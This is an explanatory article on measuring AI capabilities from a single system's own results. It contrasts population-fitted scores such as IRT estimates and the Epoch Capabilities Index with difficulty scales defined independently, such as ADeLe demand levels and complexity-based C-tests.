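# Non-populational measurement of AI capabilities: estimating a system's abilities from its own results

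## What does it mean to measure an AI system without reference to other systems?

Non-populational measurement of AI capabilities is the estimation of what an AI system can do from its own test results, without using the results of any other system. "Population" here has its statistical meaning, the whole group under study. In a high-jump competition, the height an athlete clears, say 1.96 metres, doesn't depend on who else competes, but her finishing place does, and it changes if officials disqualify someone who placed above her. Several well-known capability scores for AI systems are more like the place than the height. Their makers fit one statistical model to a whole group of systems at once, so a system's score can change when others join the group, even though nobody has retested it.

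The alternative is to set the difficulty of tasks without using other systems' results, as officials set a high-jump bar with a tape measure, and then see how difficult a task a single system can handle. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most fully developed version of this approach, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). It consists of 16,108 test questions, each rated on 18 scales of difficulty, and a procedure for estimating a system's abilities from its answers.

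### Performance and ability

A *system* is an AI model together with its settings and tools. An *item* is a question or task in a test. *Performance* is the share of items a system gets right, so it depends on both the system and the test. *Ability* is a property that researchers infer for the system alone, and it should stay the same when hard items replace easy ones. The *demand level* of an item is how much of one ability it requires, on a fixed scale. One item can have very different levels on different scales. In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must work out where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest this might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

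An S-shaped curve, the logistic function, connects ability to success. It comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models for test results. In the simple form that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) describe in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, it reads:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how steep the curve is. Ability and difficulty enter only through the difference θ − b, which puts them on the same scale. If a is 1, a system of ability 4 has a 0.88 chance of success on an item of difficulty 2, 0.73 at difficulty 3, 0.5 at difficulty 4, and 0.27 at difficulty 5. An ability of 4 therefore means that the system succeeds half the time at difficulty 4, and it can still succeed on harder items. A larger a makes the drop sharper. If a is 3, the chance at difficulty 3 is 0.95.

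Non-populational measurement plots a single system's success against the demand level of the items, which requires many items but only one system. Zhou and colleagues call this plot a *subject characteristic curve*, where "subject" is the psychometric term for whoever or whatever takes the test. The alternative is to hold an item fixed and plot success against the ability of the test-taker, which requires many test-takers.

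The curve also shows why performance is a poor stand-in for ability. The system of ability 4 should score about 69% on a test in which half the items have difficulty 2 and half have difficulty 4. If the easier half is replaced with items of difficulty 6, the expected score falls to 31%, even though the system has not changed.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with real results. On items that mainly test knowledge of natural science, Meta's model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct averaged 62%, and its fitted curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. They then imagine repeating the 699 hardest items 500 times. Average accuracy would fall below 40%, but success *at each level* would not change, so the ability would still be 4.3. This example favors the method because the extra items are copies of old ones. If new level-5 items were harder for a reason the scale doesn't cover, they would lower the curve at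 that level and could lower the ability too, so the ability is stable only to the extent that the ratings capture what makes items difficult.

### Three things "absolute" can mean

Zhou and colleagues call their scale "absolute rather than relative". Calling a scale "absolute" tends to conflate three properties that a score can have separately: independence from other systems, independence from the mix of test items, and a fixed zero and unit.

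We can calculate the percentage of test items a model answers correctly without testing any other system. But as the Llama case shows, that percentage depends on the mix of items in the test.

An Elo rating, used to rank chess players, is calculated from wins and losses against rated opponents, so it depends on who those opponents are. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, treats this as the main problem with contests between systems, because results are hard to compare when two competitions have different entrants.

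Ability estimates from item response theory (IRT) are only partly independent of other systems. The model adjusts for each item's difficulty, so the result depends less on the mix of items, but it usually estimates those difficulties from the results of a group of systems.

A measurement can have a fixed zero and unit and still depend on others' results. A sprinter's winning margin of 0.2 seconds has both, but it depends on the runner-up's time. IQ lacks even a fixed unit, because its unit depends on the spread of scores in a group. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, notes that test-makers set the average at 100 and then scale the scores to a standard deviation that is commonly 15 in the United States and 25 in Europe. A person one standard deviation above the average would score 115 on the American scale and 125 on the European one.

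A capability scale can be called absolute in more than one sense. For non-populational measurement, the most important sense is that the definitions of its levels don't mention the systems under test. A scale of written difficulty levels can meet this condition without establishing whether the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. People also still choose the definitions. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that evaluators choose, and this applies equally to scales defined without reference to other systems.

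### Norms and criteria

Educational researchers had a version of this argument sixty years ago. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, which worked well for filling a limited number of places. After the war he turned to programmed instruction, in which students work through material in small steps and the designers revise it until nearly everyone learns it. Scores clustered near the top, so ranking the students became pointless. According to James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), this led Glaser in 1963 to propose another way to interpret a score.

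Glaser called the older way of interpreting a test score *norm-referenced*, meaning that it places a person within a group. A *criterion-referenced* interpretation compares the person with a description of the tasks to be done. Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. "She can spell 90% of the words on the list" is criterion-referenced. "She is at the 78th percentile" is norm-referenced, and the same answers could have put her at the 98th or the 30th, depending on who else took the test. Popham insists that the labels apply to interpretations, not tests, since one set of answers supports both.

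Glaser wrote that the new kind of reading rests on "an absolute standard of quality", a phrase Fulcher and Svalberg (2013) quote in *Limited aspects of reality*. A year before writing this, he and a colleague had illustrated the idea with machinists. A trade can describe what an apprentice, a journeyman and a master must each be able to do, and then judge a worker's competence in a way that is "independent of the performance of others".

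Glaser's distinction is close to the one between populational and non-populational measurement, but it concerns how people read a score rather than how they calculate it. An evaluator can compute an ability from one system's answers and then report it as a rank among forty models. An evaluator can also fit abilities jointly over forty models and then explain each one by the kind of item that the model gets right half the time. That reading is criterion-referenced, but adding a forty-first model still changes the ability estimates.

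Comparisons with "the average human" are norm-referenced too, with people as the norm group. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that claims of human-level performance depend on the benchmark and the sample of people who took it.

### Where the term comes from

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this kind of measurement in 1927, when he defined the "altitude" of an intellect as the degree of difficulty at which it attains a given percentage of success. This is very nearly the modern definition of ability. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, uses Thorndike's passage to open *From Tasks to Tests* (2017), a chapter of his book *The Measure of All Minds*. In the preceding chapter, *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (2017), he looks for a definition of difficulty that requires no test-takers, and settles on the logarithm of the number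 of computing steps needed to find the simplest acceptable way of doing the task.

In 2018, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied IRT to game-playing programs and admitted that all their indicators were "populational". They found it odd that a program's ability in a single-player game should change because somebody had added other programs to the pool. They suggested a "non-populational notion of difficulty" derived from the tasks themselves. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues took up this idea in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), which describes two non-populational measures and applies them to people, rats, monkeys and machines. Capability is roughly how far up the difficulty scale an individual gets, and generality is how consistently it succeeds below that point. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues, including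 Hernández-Orallo, defined a measurement of an AI system as non-populational if it depends only on the individual and not on the rest of the population.

The usage of "populational" is not quite settled. In the glossary to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) call a measurement populational if it depends on the whole population of subjects *or instances*. Percentage correct on a benchmark might then count as populational too. The narrower 2025 definition is more useful because it separates dependence on other systems from dependence on the mix of items.

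### Why anyone would want it

Measuring a system without reference to others is most plainly useful for comparing systems across time. Psychologists can use group-based scores because human populations change slowly. The pool of AI models changes every few months, as the ADeLe Team points out in a note urging other researchers to adopt its method. The team objects on this ground to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits jointly over many models and benchmarks. *Universal Intelligence* argued more generally in 2007 that an absolute measure means more than an IQ-style one, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the spread of machine performance keeps shifting. Competition organisers can keep old entrants in the pool as a fixed point, but *AI Evaluation* warns that new systems may then specialise in beating old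 and weak opponents.

Thresholds need a fixed scale even more, and someone has to describe that scale before setting a threshold on it. A developer's promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability means little if that level changes as other models improve. Zhou and colleagues complain that safety evaluators use the word "capability" for levels that nobody has defined or scaled. The history of criterion-referenced testing shows the risk of concentrating on the threshold itself. According to Fulcher and Svalberg, "criterion" originally meant real performance in some domain, but testing specialists later reinterpreted it as a cut-off score, and so focused on where to set the cut-off and gave less attention to what performance above and below it involved.

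An evaluator may also have only one new system to test, without the time or access to test thirty others. IRT can handle this up to a point. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo note that once someone has estimated the difficulties from a group of systems, an evaluator can score a new system without re-estimating them. That score needs no further results from other systems, but it still depends on the original group's results through the difficulties.

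### What every such method needs

In the formula above, ability θ and difficulty b appear only as a difference, so one system's answers cannot separate them if both are unknown. A score of 50% could come from a weak system on easy items or a strong system on hard ones. IRT separates the two by comparing many systems on the same items. A non-populational method has to get the difficulties from another source, and it then needs enough answers from the one system to locate its curve.

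The number of items needed depends on the precision wanted. Suppose a system's true success rate at some level is one half. With 25 items at that level, the standard error of the observed rate is 10 percentage points. When a equals 1, the curve falls by about 25 points per level at its midpoint, so the standard error corresponds to roughly 0.4 of a level. With 2,500 items, it shrinks to 0.04 of a level. The test must also include items hard enough that the system fails some of them, because a perfect score shows only that the system's ability lies somewhere above the test.

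Both requirements have become easier to meet. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives two reasons why group-based methods are less necessary for AI than they were for people. Language models can now apply a written difficulty scale to items cheaply, and an AI system will answer thousands of questions, which few people could be asked to do.

A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on other systems' results can still be the wrong one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed, among other cases, ten rats in a memory test where difficulty was the number of odours a rat had to remember, up to about seventy. This scale has a true zero and a natural unit, and it doesn't depend on how other rats perform. Yet for most of the rats, the curve of success against difficulty was nearly flat because success hardly depended on the number of odours. Knowing a rat's score and the difficulty of the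 next trial therefore gave little help in predicting whether it would succeed.

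## Why do some scores change when other systems are added?

Item response theory (IRT) separates ability from difficulty by comparing the results of many systems. It uses a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, where 1 marks a success and 0 a failure. From this table alone, it estimates an ability for every system and a difficulty for every item. An item is rated as hard if few systems solved it and those few did well on other items. A system is rated as able if it solved many items, including hard ones. The ability and difficulty estimates therefore depend on each other, which the ADeLe Team criticizes as "circularity", but most tables still give a definite solution.

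### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It uses the logistic curve for a system of ability θ and an item of difficulty b, with the slope a set to 1 for every item. One way to fit it starts with a rough difficulty for each item, based on the share of systems that failed it. The analyst holds these difficulties fixed and finds the ability at which each system's expected number of successes equals its actual number. The analyst then holds the abilities fixed and finds the difficulty at which the expected number of systems solving each item equals the actual number. Repeating these two steps until the values stop changing gives the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable.

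Under the Rasch model, a system's estimated ability on a given set of items depends only on how many it solves. Two systems that each solve 30 of the same 50 items get the same estimate, whichever 30 they solved. The two-parameter model also gives each item a slope, and items with steeper slopes count for more in the ability estimate. It estimates slopes and difficulties from all the systems' results, so adding a system can change how much an item counts as well as how hard it is rated. A three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses, which suits multiple-choice questions.

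### An arbitrary zero and unit

Because only the product a(θ − b) matters, a system of ability 4 has the same chance on an item of difficulty 3 with slope 1 as a system of ability 104 has on an item of difficulty 103, or a system of ability 8 on an item of difficulty 6 with slope 0.5. No table of results, however large, can favour one of these descriptions over another. The analyst has to choose the zero, and in the two-parameter model the unit as well. (The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting all slopes to 1, so that one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.72.)

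Evaluators commonly set the group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Suppose systems A, B and C have abilities 1, 2 and 3 on some underlying scale. Their average is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so their reported scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If system D, with ability 6, is added, the average rises to 3 and the standard deviation to 1.87, and the four scores become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. C's score falls from the highest in the group to the average, even though C has answered no new questions.

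This kind of change only relabels the scores, like switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The gap between A and B still equals the gap between B and C, and anyone with both sets of scores can convert one into the other. A convention would solve this, but relabelling is not the whole problem.

### Difficulties that move

The deeper trouble is that new systems also change the estimated difficulties, and no conversion formula undoes that.

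Suppose A, B and C all failed an item. Raising the item's estimated difficulty always makes those failures more probable, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. In practice, software drops the item or uses a prior assumption to keep the estimate finite. If we then add D, which solves the item, and keep the four abilities at 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best estimate of the item's difficulty becomes about 4.8.

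C's score depends on that number. Say C had also taken four other items, of difficulties 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and had solved two of them, which gives it an ability of 3. While the unsolved item was infinitely hard, C's failure on it carried no information. At difficulty 4.8, C had about one chance in seven of solving it, so the failure now counts slightly against C. Its estimated ability falls to about 2.8. A had almost no chance on the item at either difficulty, so A's estimate barely changes and the gap between A and C shrinks. (A full refit would adjust everything else too.)

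If the item has a single true difficulty for the estimates to approach, this change can be defended as learning, because D's success revealed something about the item and the new estimate of C is better than the old one. When systems differ in kind, the item may have no single true difficulty, and benchmarks give a clear example of this.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, using a model's score on a benchmark in place of its chance of success on a question. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the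 benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's capability must rise by about 35 points to lift its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

Fitting systems together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 50% on benchmark P and 27% on benchmark Q, and both benchmarks have slope 1. Then Q is one unit harder than P. Model Y has taken only Q and scored 50%, so its ability is one unit above P's difficulty and it should score about 73% on P. This prediction depends entirely on X's scores to link the two benchmarks. Now model W is added, with a score of 50% on both. W's scores imply that P and Q are equally hard, so the fit estimates a compromise gap of about half a unit. Y's predicted score on P falls from 73% to 62%, although Y has not been retested.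 The gap is one unit for systems like X and zero for systems like W, so better data would not reveal a single true value. The estimate depends on how many systems of each kind are in the group.

In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. To set the scale's arbitrary zero and unit, they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale, which they say means little by itself. Epoch's present version uses Bayesian methods to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of plausible values for each. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

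Benchmarks on which few models have scored well pose a milder form of the unsolved-item problem. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high for this reason. Nearly all the scores on those benchmarks lay on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a wide range of difficulties fits the scores about equally well.

Epoch AI's notes on the index say that absolute ECI values "are meaningless by themselves", call the scale arbitrary, and compare it to an IQ test. They do claim that the scale is linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps. Ho and colleagues' own checks give this objection some support. When they replaced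 the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve. The two curves space models differently near the ends of a benchmark, and the fits don't establish which spacing is right.

Elo ratings use the same S-curve with an opponent in place of the item. A player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's lead in rating points, so a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. On leaderboards such as LMArena, the "games" are votes by people who compare two models' answers. According to the forum essay, the Elo scale has a real meaning, the chance of winning, but that meaning applies only to beating others. A student whose chance of outscoring another on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then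 to 88% has not necessarily gained two equal units of mathematical ability.

### Abilities that vanish when everyone has them

ECI assumes one underlying ability. Other researchers have asked how many abilities there are, and they usually use factor analysis, which depends even more directly on the population. It starts from correlations between tests across a group of systems. If systems that do well on test 1 also tend to do well on tests 2 and 3, researchers use a hidden quantity, called a factor, to account for the pattern.

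Studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao, Conway and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. They chose the names after seeing which tests went with which factor, and the names fit loosely. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor also covered tests labelled as domain knowledge, commonsense reasoning and deductive reasoning. A few months later, Ilić (2023) found a single general factor, in a paper now titled *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. *Quantifying construct validity* describes a model from this line of work with two factors, one that weighs heavily on every benchmark and another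 that mixes reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, on nearly the same data that ECI uses. Two components explained most of the variation. One was roughly what ECI measures. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding but weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt ECI with several dimensions, added human reference groups, and found four dimensions: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "Legacy QA".

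A small example shows how the group of systems can produce such disagreements. Four systems take three tests. All of them score 100 in reading. In arithmetic word problems they score 40, 50, 60 and 70, and in essay writing 60, 50, 70 and 40. Because reading scores never vary, they correlate with nothing and no factor can represent reading, even though every system needs it for the other two tests. Arithmetic and essays have a correlation of −0.4, so there is no sign of a general ability. Adding a fifth system that cannot read and scores 0 on everything produces a strong general factor, although the original four have not changed. The correlation between arithmetic and essays rises to +0.76, and reading now has a correlation of 0.91 with each of them.

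If every system scores 0 on a test of some ability, the scores also don't vary, and the ability can't be detected from them until the first system acquires it. The ADeLe Team makes the general argument that each new generation of AI models may share abilities that the previous one lacked.

The team blames the conflicting counts mainly on changing groups of models and narrow sets of benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues call a different sample of models the most likely reason why the two 2023 studies disagreed. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also used different tests and statistical methods, and nobody has changed only the models while keeping the tests and method the same. A defender of factor analysis can also answer that it is meant to describe how the members of a group differ, not to list everything a system can do, and those differences may be what someone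 choosing between the models wants to know.

### Rasch's reply

Decades before language models, Rasch showed that, if his model holds, some comparisons do not depend on who else took the test. He called this property *specific objectivity*, and it is the best answer to the objection that scores depend on the population tested.

The derivation is short. In the Rasch model the odds of success, P(success) divided by P(failure), equal e^(θ − b). Take two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂, and look only at systems that solve exactly one of them. For a system of ability θ, the odds that the solved item is item 1 are

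e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁)

The ability θ has cancelled out. If the difficulties are 2 and 3, systems that solve exactly one of the two items will solve the easier one about 2.7 times as often as the harder one, whether the systems are weak or strong. Any group of systems can therefore be used to compare the two items, though some groups contain more systems that solve exactly one, and only those are informative.

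Under the Rasch model, two systems can be compared using only the items that exactly one of them solved. If A alone solved 60 and B alone solved 20, A's ability exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 60/20, or about 1.1 units. This calculation uses neither item difficulties nor results from other systems, so adding systems to the pool doesn't change how A compares with B. The claim that every IRT score depends on the population is therefore too broad, although the calculation gives only the difference between two systems and doesn't show what either can do.

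All of this depends on the model's assumptions that only one ability matters and that all items have the same slope. If the slopes differ, the cancellation fails. For example, if item 1 has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, and item 2 has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, the odds become e^(4 − θ). Among systems that solve exactly one of the items, the odds that they solve item 1 rather than item 2 are about 20 to 1 at ability 1, but about 1 to 7 at ability 6. Which item appears easier therefore depends on whether the group tested is weak or strong.

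ECI lacks specific objectivity because it gives each benchmark its own slope. Separate slopes are hard to avoid, since a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steeper curve than one with a wide mix of difficulties, even if every question follows the Rasch model. ECI still has the weaker guarantee that, if the two-parameter model is correct, the true capabilities and difficulties are the same in every group of systems, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Adding systems then only makes the estimates more precise.

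The dispute therefore depends on how well one number per model fits the scores, and for ECI it fits fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40 (1 would be perfect). But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. The example with models X and W has the same conditions. If the next batch of models is unusually strong at coding for its overall level, the fit should make SWE-bench Verified look easier, and other models' scores on it will then count for less.

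### Anchors and frozen difficulties

A simpler remedy is to fix the scores of two systems as anchors. In the earlier example with systems A, B and C, fixing A at 100 and C at 120 puts B at 110. When D joins, the standardised scores all change, but converting them so that A is again 100 and C again 120 returns B to 110 and puts D at 150. Two anchors determine both the zero and the unit of the scale, so they remove this kind of drift completely. Psychometricians use the same idea to *link* two tests that different groups took at different times. They include some of the same items in both tests, or have some people take both, and use the overlap to convert one scale into the other.

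Epoch's method treats the scores of two anchor models as exact by definition, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them. Errors in the anchors' own estimates therefore affect every other model's score. If new results moved GPT-5 5% further from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the underlying fit, a model at 90 would rise to about 92 with no change in its own estimate. The choice of anchor can also change. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch gives the upper anchor as GPT-5 at its medium setting, but an Epoch table with data to December 2025 uses GPT-5 at its high setting. Since a system includes its settings, these are two different anchors. Epoch says it may revisit the anchor points as it adds models and benchmarks.

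With anchoring, item difficulties can also still change. An evaluator can prevent this by freezing them, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggested. Systems added later then cannot affect a system's score, so in practice the scale is as stable as a non-populational one. But freezing also makes the original group's worst estimates permanent, such as the difficulty of an item that no system in that group solved.

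Frozen items also become less useful once new systems solve nearly all of them. The evaluator needs harder items, but ordinary IRT can't estimate the difficulty of an item that no system has attempted. They must then test the new items on a new group of systems and link the two scales, and each link adds some error. The linear logistic test model, an extension of IRT, reduces this problem by calculating an item's difficulty from a list of the demands it makes, so it can handle new items. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the weight of each demand still comes from the results of a whole group of systems, and may change with the group.

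Epoch AI holds no values fixed between fits. Its *FAQ* explains that it refits all the data jointly, and that "values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". A model's score can therefore change when other systems are added, but the size of the change remains an open question.

### How far have ECI scores moved?

Two tables from Epoch AI allow a rough check. One accompanies *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and covers models up to December 2025. The other comes from a later analysis that used the index as it stood on 1 September 2026. Both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a change in the scale's zero point or unit cannot explain the differences between the two tables' scores.

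| Model | ECI, data to December 2025 | ECI, September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 149.97 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.59 | 146.47 | +1.88 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 |
| Llama 2-70B | 113.64 | 113.57 | −0.07 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.44 | 95.96 | +4.52 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.73 | 62.85 | +11.12 |

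Scores near the top changed little. Excluding GPT-5, the twenty highest-scoring models in the earlier table moved by an average of 0.8 points, about three weeks of progress at the rate Epoch reports for the leading models. The weakest models moved much more, and those in the table moved up. Llama 2-70B, which scores between these groups, did not move. All eight new values lie within the earlier table's uncertainty intervals, which are several points wide near the top and much wider at the bottom. The interval for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B ran from 5 to 73.

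Comparing the tables does not isolate the effect of adding systems. Epoch also gathered new benchmark results between the two tables, possibly including some for old models, and the earlier table included models from before 2023, which the standard index leaves out. A clean test would fit the same results twice, with and without the added systems. Epoch came closest to this when it checked the earlier table and found that adding the pre-2023 models and their scores barely changed the order of the others. The largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd place, and the third-largest was one place. Epoch gives only ranks for this comparison and says the scores may have shifted slightly.

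Scores have also drifted somewhat over shorter periods. In June, ProPakistani (2026) reported Epoch's scores as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7, so each had gained between one and a little over two points in under three months.

A change of a point either way is trivial on a chart of progress over several years, but it matters more for a legal or contractual threshold. A rule that took effect at 153.2 would have covered Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2 on the earlier figures, and the reverse on the later ones. The intervals are too wide to justify so precise a threshold on this scale. With a non-populational score, though, competitors' results cannot move a system across a threshold if it has not been retested.

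The choice of benchmarks may affect ECI as much as the choice of models. Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times and re-estimated the yearly gain in capability each time. The median was 0.54 units, close to the main estimate of 0.55, but the results ranged from 0.43 to 0.64. They also note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Anthropic calculates its own ECI, which combines internal and external benchmarks, according to an unofficial summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's.

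### The economy of pooling

The remaining argument for populational scores is that they require little new testing or computation. Ho and colleagues ran no new tests for their analysis. They used existing scores, many from other people's leaderboards and papers, and the fit took a few seconds at most. They could include benchmarks whose makers publish only an average, which methods that need a system's answer to each question can't use. They could also include old models that nobody would now pay to retest. Other researchers have used IRT to pick a small, informative subset of a benchmark's questions and estimate a new model's score on the whole benchmark from that subset.

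Pooling also helps when a system has given only a few answers. An estimate from those answers alone would be very uncertain, and other systems' results on the same items reduce that uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues accept this for people, and note that psychologists rarely build a model from one person's answers alone.

ECI is the practical choice for someone who has an incomplete set of published scores and wants to know today roughly which of two hundred models is the most capable. A model's ECI score depends on which other models are included, but this does little harm for that purpose.

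## How can a task's difficulty be set without testing a population of systems?

The simplest way to set a task's difficulty without test results is to count something in the task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the number of digits in an arithmetic problem. Anyone can count the digits, the count doesn't depend on who takes the test, and longer problems are easy to write. If a system gets each column of an addition right 99% of the time, it should solve 95% of five-digit sums and 61% of fifty-digit sums, and its success rate should fall to one half at about 69 digits.

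Counting digits misses other things that make a sum hard. Both 5,555 + 4,444 and 5,678 + 4,567 have four-digit numbers, but the first needs no carrying and the second needs it in every column. An evaluator could count carries as well, but would then have to decide how much difficulty a carry adds compared with an extra digit. Counts of different things are also hard to compare. For example, the counts alone don't show whether a ten-digit sum is harder than a logic puzzle with six premises.

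### Difficulty as computation

Algorithmic information theory offers a common unit by defining the complexity of a string of letters as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print ten thousand a's, but a program that prints ten thousand random letters has to contain them all.

In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo used this idea to build the C-test, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) with one that skips every other letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. Hernández-Orallo set these complexities without using anyone's answers. When people took the test, they solved fewer items as the complexity rose.

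Plain complexity is impossible to compute in general, because there is no sure way to tell whether a shorter program that is still running will ever print the series. The C-test therefore uses a variant by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which adds a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)] over all programs p that print x

This quantity also measures how long a blind search would take to find the program. Trying programs in order of length means going through about 2^L of them to reach one that is L bits long. If each runs for t steps, the search takes about 2^L × t steps, which doubles with each extra bit of length. The base-2 logarithm of that number is L + log₂ t, the same sum as in the formula. A 10-bit program that runs for 64 steps therefore has a difficulty of 16, which corresponds to about 65,000 steps of search.

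*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) and *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) extended the method beyond letter series, a narrow kind of task, to tasks in which the test-taker acts and the world responds. The difficulty of such a task depends on the complexity of an acceptable policy, meaning a rule for acting that does well enough. The tester has to choose what counts as "well enough", and this choice affects the difficulty. For example, a simple rule may be enough to win 60% of games against a given opponent, while winning 95% may require a complicated one.

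Other researchers have hoped to build a universal test on this theory. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed one that a tester could stop at any time. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) argues that a test for any kind of subject should be based on computation, and that the Turing test and IQ tests are too closely tied to humans. More recently, in *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues offer a "human-agnostic" test for current AI models, with items of increasing complexity.

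Difficulty computed from the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a single instruction for "move three letters on", the series a, d, g, j becomes simpler. Changing the language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a string of a million bits but matters a good deal when an easy item and a harder one differ in complexity by three.

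The bigger problem is that program length ignores how familiar a fact is. Most people find it harder to name the capital of Burkina Faso than the capital of France because they have rarely seen the answer, but the shortest program that prints "Ouagadougou" is barely longer than the one that prints "Paris". Most AI benchmarks contain questions of this sort, and nobody knows how to calculate the complexity of choosing a treatment for a patient.

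Zhou and colleagues considered setting some of their levels with computer-generated problems, for instance by adding reasoning steps one at a time. They decided against it because each kind of problem would produce its own scale, which would be too narrow for general use and impossible to compare with the others.

### Difficulty from a formula

The Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer offered a way to weigh a digit against a carry in 1973. His linear logistic test model keeps the Rasch curve but replaces each item's separate difficulty with a weighted sum of its features:

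b = c + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Each q is the amount of a feature in the item, each w is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 0, each digit adds 0.1 and each carry adds 0.4. Then 5,555 + 4,444, which has no carries, has a difficulty of 0.4, and 5,678 + 4,567, which has four, has a difficulty of 2.0. A pupil of ability 1 has a 65% chance of getting the first sum right and a 27% chance of getting the second right. A six-digit sum with two carries can be given a difficulty of 1.4 before anyone has tried it.

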